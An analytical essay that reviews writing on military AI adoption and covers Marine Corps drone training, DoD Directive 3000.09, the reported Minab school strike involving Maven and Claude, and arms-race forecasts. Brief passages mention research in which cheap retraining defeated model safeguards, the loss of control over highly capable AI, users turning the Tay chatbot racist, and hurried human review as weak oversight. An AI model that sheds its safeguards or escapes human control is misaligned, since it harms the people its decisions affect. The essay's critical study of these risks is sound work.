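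Officers also need enough statistics to see a model's limits. In the 2023 scenario of Fragmented Development, the chairman has spent much of her career arguing against entrenched ideas about intuition and trying to explain Bayes' theorem to fellow officers. As a hypothetical case, suppose that ten of 1,000 vehicles are missile launchers, and that software flags 90 percent of the launchers but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles. It flags 9 launchers and about 50 other vehicles, so the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is 9 ÷ (9 + 49.5), or about 15 percent. An officer who has heard only that the software finds 90 percent of launchers could badly misjudge that chance.

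*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023) presents its demands about data through a fictional chairman, an old general who despises the "geeks". He complains that civilians have never seen the old contracts and legal rules that obstruct data sharing. He also says they forget that battlefield bandwidth is far below what they have at home, and that image recognition needs pictures of enemy vehicles from every angle and in all weather. He is right on all of these points. Steckler reports that the manager of an Army program for supplying trusted AI described the service's data in 2024 as scattered and unlabeled, and that the Navy was capturing only a tiny share of the data its warships produced. An armed force therefore has to rewrite the contracts, label its records and collect the pictures, which is slow work that earns few people promotion.

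Jensen and colleagues would judge change in command by whether the services build new command arrangements and "entirely new formations", which outsiders can check. Their fictional chairman wonders why a small training mission in Africa needs a division headquarters, when she once did the same work with a few intelligence officers and special operators. They want fewer layers of command and more reliance on data shared across a battle network, and they expect real change to force the services to rewrite their basic doctrine. They also want civilians, scientists and allies in the debate. They write that if nine of ten officers agree on a new concept, the tenth has a duty to question it.

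They are less patient with dissent from the bureaucracy, whose members they call "court eunuchs and mandarins". Some of those officials test weapons and review contracts. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants the Pentagon to keep testing and oversight but modernize them, because soldiers will not use systems they distrust. His view seems right, and it is more consistent with the duty to dissent than the insult is.

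### The "Clausewitzian Third Wave"

The old general belongs to a movement that a civilian writer in the story calls the "Clausewitzian Third Wave". Its members are officers who spent their early careers fighting insurgents and came to doubt that technology changes war much. They argue in chat groups, write war college papers about admired Marine generals, and insist on a person in every cockpit. They say war is a human struggle, and so they put off decisions about new units and untested concepts. The general drives a refurbished sports car while a digital assistant called Chesty reads him the news in the voice of a Second World War marine.

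The general in the satire shares its authors' view that war remains human and that judgment matters, but they draw different conclusions. They want experiments with different mixtures of people and software, while he has taken part in such experiments since he was a captain and learned only to laugh at them. In one, a lance corporal held a tortoise shell in front of his face and crept up on an automated sentry, which misclassified him as an endangered species. Steckler mentions a real trial in which marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Such trials are useful if someone then fixes the faults they reveal.

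Real skeptics are harder to mock because they may also want the force to change. Ian Brown, who criticized Cuomo's drone proposals on similar grounds in 2017, wanted marines to train for the loss of their networks.

### A trial with drones

Cuomo later had a chance to apply his own advice. In December 2024 the Marine Corps recognized how far behind it was with first-person-view drones, and in January 2025 it formed a 12-member Attack Drone Team under his Weapons Training Battalion. According to Defense One's *How the Marines’ attack drone team is defining UAV warfare* (2025), the team began flying radio-controlled drones in February and added fiber-optic ones, which are much harder to jam, in July. Cuomo expected a first manual in August, and a 90-page handbook came out that month.

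In November the team trained part of a Marine unit deployed in the Caribbean. After classes, 30 hours on simulators and live firing in Puerto Rico, 14 marines qualified as operators and 11 as payload specialists, who arm the drones. Two did not pass, according to DefenseScoop's *In a sign of more to come, the Corps certified forward-deployed Marines*. Cuomo said the drones had extended the marines' reach from about 1,000 meters to 20 kilometers.

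Two competitions, one near Washington and one in Okinawa, had produced another 33 certifications by the end of the year, bringing the total to 58, according to Nix (2025) in *Marine Corps launches new drone training program*. The Corps then set up six pilot courses at seven regional hubs, with Cuomo's battalion as the interim center, and promised to certify hundreds more marines within months. It planned to equip every infantry battalion, reconnaissance battalion and littoral combat team to use attack drones by May 2026.

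On April 30, 2026, Cuomo said the Corps had gone from no FPV attack drones in October to more than 3,500. (He presumably meant drones issued to ordinary units, since his team had been flying them since February 2025.) Marine Corps Times (2026), which reported the figure, did not say how many marines had been certified or how many battalions equipped, so the drone count alone doesn't show whether the Corps kept its promise for May. *Marine Corps creates new small drone training unit* (Sampson, 2026) reports that in July the Corps announced a Robotics Integration Group in California to standardize training, doctrine and tactics for small drones. The group is a new formation, as the authors' test requires, but its job is to teach and write doctrine rather than to fight.

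For a large bureaucracy this is quick. Steckler points out that the US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. But conditions were unusually good. The commandant and the defense secretary both wanted drones, Ukraine had shown how to use them, and Cuomo expected to pay about $2,000 for a small drone where the Pentagon had been paying $200,000. The program also suited the old idea that every marine is a rifleman. Cuomo compared his team to the Marine Corps Shooting Team, which an earlier commandant had created to make poor marksmen into good ones. Three years earlier, he and his co-authors had made fun of an imaginary general who clung to that motto. The drones seem to have spread partly because riflemen could see how they were useful, which supports the book's idea of resonance more than its call for new thinking about war.

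The program offers little evidence about AI because a person steers each of these drones, and Steckler notes that most FPV drones are only as effective as their pilots. The team has tried software that can lock onto a target, but its courses mainly teach people to fly, arm and supervise the use of drones. Cuomo has shown that a service can reorganize its training around a cheap new weapon in little more than a year. It is still unclear whether a service could do the same with software that takes over part of a commander's work.

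### When change does harm

Four cases chosen by the authors cannot prove a general theory, and the evidence within them is uneven. Venable counted 43 pages on radar and about 12 and a half on SAGE. She found no convincing evidence that the Air Force of the 1950s was open to new missions because it was new. A single book by Richard Whittle accounts for about 40 percent of the sourcing in the Predator chapter. She also thought the conclusion hard to dispute, since hardly anyone would argue that technology does best among isolated groups that are not allowed to experiment.

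A more damaging objection comes from Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, who finds that radical change can make an armed force worse at fighting. As *Exploring Military UAV Innovation Strategies* summarizes his 2022 article, the risk grows when a service takes on more commitments with fewer resources, because its leaders are then tempted to stake too much on something new.

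Tuck (2023), a British scholar of land warfare, takes his main example from Britain in the same decades as Chain Home. Between the wars, the British army adopted tanks, created an Experimental Mechanized Force, held inventive exercises and wrote a doctrine of rapid maneuver. Yet it did poorly in North Africa in 1941 and 1942 because it relied too much on tanks and too little on cooperation with infantry and artillery. Jensen and colleagues also draw a lesson from the tanks of that period, but they warn of the opposite mistake, distributing tanks among infantry units instead of building armored ones.

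An army could therefore pass the Cuomo group's test of new formations and still lose battles. The group's best answer is the tenth officer, who might have asked in 1935 what the tanks would do without infantry. But its two-by-two table leaves out a force that is open to change and chooses badly. The Marine Corps took this risk when it gave up its tanks to pay for missiles and drones, a plan Cuomo defended. His FPV program is much safer by Kuo's standard because it gives existing squads a cheap weapon and takes little away from them. The Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025) quotes Kuo as saying that a country cannot leave such choices to its military alone, and Cuomo's group agrees.

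## What follows for the risks of military AI and for claims about automation?

An armed force can pick the wrong technology, as the British army did with its tanks, but it can also pick a useful one and use it carelessly. In *Algorithms at War*, Jensen and colleagues concluded that the institutions using AI posed a more serious risk than any near-term application of the technology. On this view, an officer who follows a program he does not understand, in a headquarters that rewards speed, is more dangerous than the program by itself. The comparison is hard to test because every program that reaches a battlefield is used by an institution. It still implies that anyone investigating a disaster should examine the headquarters as well as the code.

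### How the ghost gets in

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined "ghost in the machine" to mock the idea that the mind is a separate thing hidden inside the body. Jensen and colleagues borrowed the phrase to describe something real, the old assumptions and hidden reasoning inside an AI system that shape decisions unnoticed.

Suppose a commander's software estimates an 80 percent chance of an attack tonight (the number is invented). The program has combined thousands of patterns in old data, and he cannot see which mattered, so he may not know enough to question the figure. He may also prefer not to, because if he ignores a reasonable-looking warning and people die, he will have to explain himself. Speed makes this worse, since the software can have a response ready while he is still thinking. If the response is a mistake, it may be hard to say who is responsible, because the programmer never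 ordered it, the analyst only passed on the result, and the commander relied on both.

Commanders have always received bad advice, but they could ask an intelligence officer which reports he had used and how old they were. Software that keeps learning after release adds another difficulty, because earlier tests may miss faults it picks up later. Jensen and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that other Twitter accounts turned racist in less than a day.

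Their remedies take up only a few sentences. Soldiers, commanders and civilian leaders should learn when to question what a system produces. Institutions should hold people accountable for how they use these systems, and oversight should restrain that use. The systems should become "even narrower". A narrow program might only look for missile launchers in photographs, while a broader one would also rank the launchers and choose the weapons. The authors add that restraint would make a state's intentions easier for its adversaries to read.

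The advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify who should carry it out. The Pentagon also went against the advice to keep AI systems narrow when it added Claude, a general-purpose language model, to its targeting software.

### Swarm enthusiasts and "slaughterbots"

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, showed a United Nations meeting a film about "slaughterbots", cheap drones that anyone can buy and use to kill. In the film, governments and private groups send the drones anonymously against opponents, including rebellious students, until society breaks down. Jensen and colleagues criticize both such warnings and the promise of "risk-free war by AI swarms". They call the enthusiasts technological determinists, who expect technology to determine how war will change. They think both the enthusiasts and the activists pay too little attention to the institutions and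 people between the technology and its effects on war. They fear that the two views together will produce threat inflation, an exaggerated sense of danger that distorts defense budgets and policy.

Enthusiasts can inflate threats, because anyone who promises that swarms will win wars implies that a rival's swarms will too. Cuomo did this himself with the imagined disaster that opens his December 2017 article.

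The argument works less well against the film, because a militia that buys its drones online is not slowed by the procurement rules and service culture that slow the Marine Corps. The obstacles that make the authors skeptical mostly affect states with large bureaucracies, and the film is frightening partly because its killers can act without one.

Jensen returned to the subject without Cuomo or Whyte. In *Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them* (2024), Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds called prophecy and alarmism about AI "both overblown". They argued that a language model reflects its training data and the questions people ask it. On their account, if a model escalates a simulated crisis, its makers gave it more escalatory material than they wanted and can train or instruct it to show restraint.

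They also cited a wargame in which national security experts managed a crisis between two nuclear rivals. The organizers varied what the players knew about the other side's AI and found no statistically significant difference in how the players judged the risk of escalation. At one point the players sent more surveillance into the rival's region, then worried that its AI would misread the move and used diplomacy to signal peaceful intentions. This is mildly reassuring about people who face an enemy's AI, but it provides little evidence about people who take advice from their own AI, where the ghost in the machine would appear.

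The essay tells officials to stop worrying about Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. It offers little support for this beyond the claim that training and instructions determine what a model does. People who fear losing control of highly capable AI doubt that claim, and the essay itself mentions research in which cheap retraining defeated models' safeguards. The essay and Cuomo's work with Jensen and Whyte concern military institutions and do not assess the danger of losing control, so their criticism of alarmists is not evidence that people could keep control of an AI much more capable than themselves.

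### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Jensen and colleagues mistook Directive 3000.09 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that a number of news reports have made the same mistake. The directive, which dates from 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It calls for "appropriate" human judgment, a flexible standard that can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without steering it or approving each shot.

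The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, break off, or get instructions from an operator. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the services field it. The deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must then notify Congress. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that shoot down missiles fired at a base or ship.

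Cuomo's proposed Warbots would therefore have needed special approval for their fully autonomous setting. He co-wrote that proposal a year before putting his name to an article that described such weapons as forbidden. A Warbot out of contact could not have requested instructions, so it would have had to break off whenever it went beyond its commander's limits.

The directive covers only weapons, so it seems to leave out software that just recommends targets. This is a large gap, because the authors' ghost is mainly a problem with the advice software gives. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI targeting process as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

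The rules may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It also kept commanders accountable at every level. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rapid update could compress testing or curtail human judgment. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published an updated directive. Almost three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 review as in force.

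### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American staffs used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and command software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

Strikes on the first day hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles from an American strike killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. O'Connor gives slightly lower figures of 156 dead, including 120 children. Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* that President Trump dismissed evidence of American responsibility as "AI" in July. American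 officials have confirmed American responsibility to several news organizations.

The causes are less certain, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) retells the fullest account, which people involved in the inquiry gave to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite pictures taken years before the attack showed separating walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed the change, but nobody entered it in the main targeting database.

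Bloomberg's sources also said, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), that Maven then recommended the site as a target. They said some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, they said, partly because of staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believes a human made the final call, but he had no published findings to go on. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

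The companies involved have said little to settle the matter. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

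If Bloomberg's sources are right, an old assumption did affect the targeting process, and people did trust the output too readily. But the assumption was recorded in a database, and anyone with the satellite pictures could have found the error without understanding a neural network. The case therefore supports the authors' claim about institutions better than their claim about hidden reasoning. It also shows how a headline can exaggerate the role of automation. The summary below IBTimes UK's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), listed outdated intelligence and reduced staffing as well as reliance on Maven.

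Human mistakes don't excuse the software, which can increase the harm by letting a staff strike more sites before anyone notices an error. If one record in a hundred is out of date, a staff that strikes 20 sites a day would hit a wrong one about every five days and could stop to find out why. At 1,000 sites a day, it would hit about ten on the first day, before it had learned anything from the first error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. He thought checking the results afterward mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

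### Is a hurried human a safeguard?

If a person approved the Minab strike, as Petraeus believes, that approval did not protect the school. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that staff have very little time to review each target. The sociologist Anthony King has argued that when commanders defer to AI, they are still making a collective human choice. In a review of his book published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the reviewer replies that choosing to defer is not the same as exercising meaningful oversight, and faults King for barely mentioning automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output.

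Even a person who has time to think may approve something terrible. *Ghost in the Machine*, a Texas National Security Review essay that has only a phrase in common with the work of Cuomo's group, notes that elected leaders chose to firebomb Tokyo and bomb Hiroshima. It calls the belief that a human "in the loop" makes war ethical a puzzling leap of faith.

Jensen and colleagues can fairly reply that they asked for training, narrower systems and limits on use as well as a signature. But that reply concedes most of the objection. A reviewer is a safeguard only if he has time, permission to refuse and some information the software did not use. An officer at Central Command who checked Maven's recommendation against the database it had used would have found that they agreed.

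The time available for each target depends partly on staffing. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift each. That is not many for an operation of this size, and they could have done much of the work before the war began. When a missile is a minute away, people don't have that time, so they have to set the limits beforehand, as the directive's rules on time and area are meant to do.

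### Does urging speed add to the danger?

In 2019 Jensen and colleagues warned that rapid, uncoordinated adoption of AI makes it harder to educate people and gives them less reason to question the technology. Yet they want the American military to adopt AI faster, and in 2023 they mocked the officials who slow it down. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy, and within weeks the country was at war, using software that many of its users trusted too much.

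Faster adoption could also make war more tempting. Gallego argued in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that going to war becomes easier once AI takes people out of decisions to kill.

The authors' best defense is that they asked for reformed staffs, data and training along with the software. Minab fits their warning about new technology in an old organization, because Maven produced lists in minutes from records that nobody had corrected for years. But a military can buy software faster than it can correct its records, so a defense secretary in a hurry can easily adopt the software and postpone the reforms. The authors would have lowered that risk by saying which reforms must come first and what should halt a program that lacks them.

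Wood and Hamilton would gain speed without dropping the tests by placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, so that review runs alongside development. This matters for machine learning because a small change in the training data can alter a model's behavior, and engineers may finish a new version before testers finish with the old one. But the companies could ignore the advisers, so someone outside the companies would still need the power to refuse a weapon.

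### Arms races and victory

*Algorithms at War* makes two forecasts that readers can now check. Jensen and colleagues wrote that AI did "not yet promise" to change which states prevail in a major conflict, and that it was not transformative enough for an arms race over particular weapons. They allowed that this might change, and noted that heavy spending abroad could encourage an "arms-race mentality", which is in some tension with the second forecast.

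Recent events have weakened that second forecast. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for its first operations, although the command still needs authorization from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Earlier in November, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). A new headquarters does not prove that rivals are arming in response to each other, but such a race is now hard to call unlikely.

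The forecast about victory has held up better. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran, now led by the son of the supreme leader killed on the first day, was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military victory. The result fits what Jensen and colleagues wrote about resolve, but it is weaker evidence about a war between equals. The United States could have bombed Iran heavily without Maven, whereas faster targeting might decide a war in which each side was trying to destroy the other's missiles first.

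The United States has had some diplomacy with China, the rival that matters most here. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Such a promise would be worth having for nuclear weapons, but it would not have prevented the strike on Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a person made the final decision.
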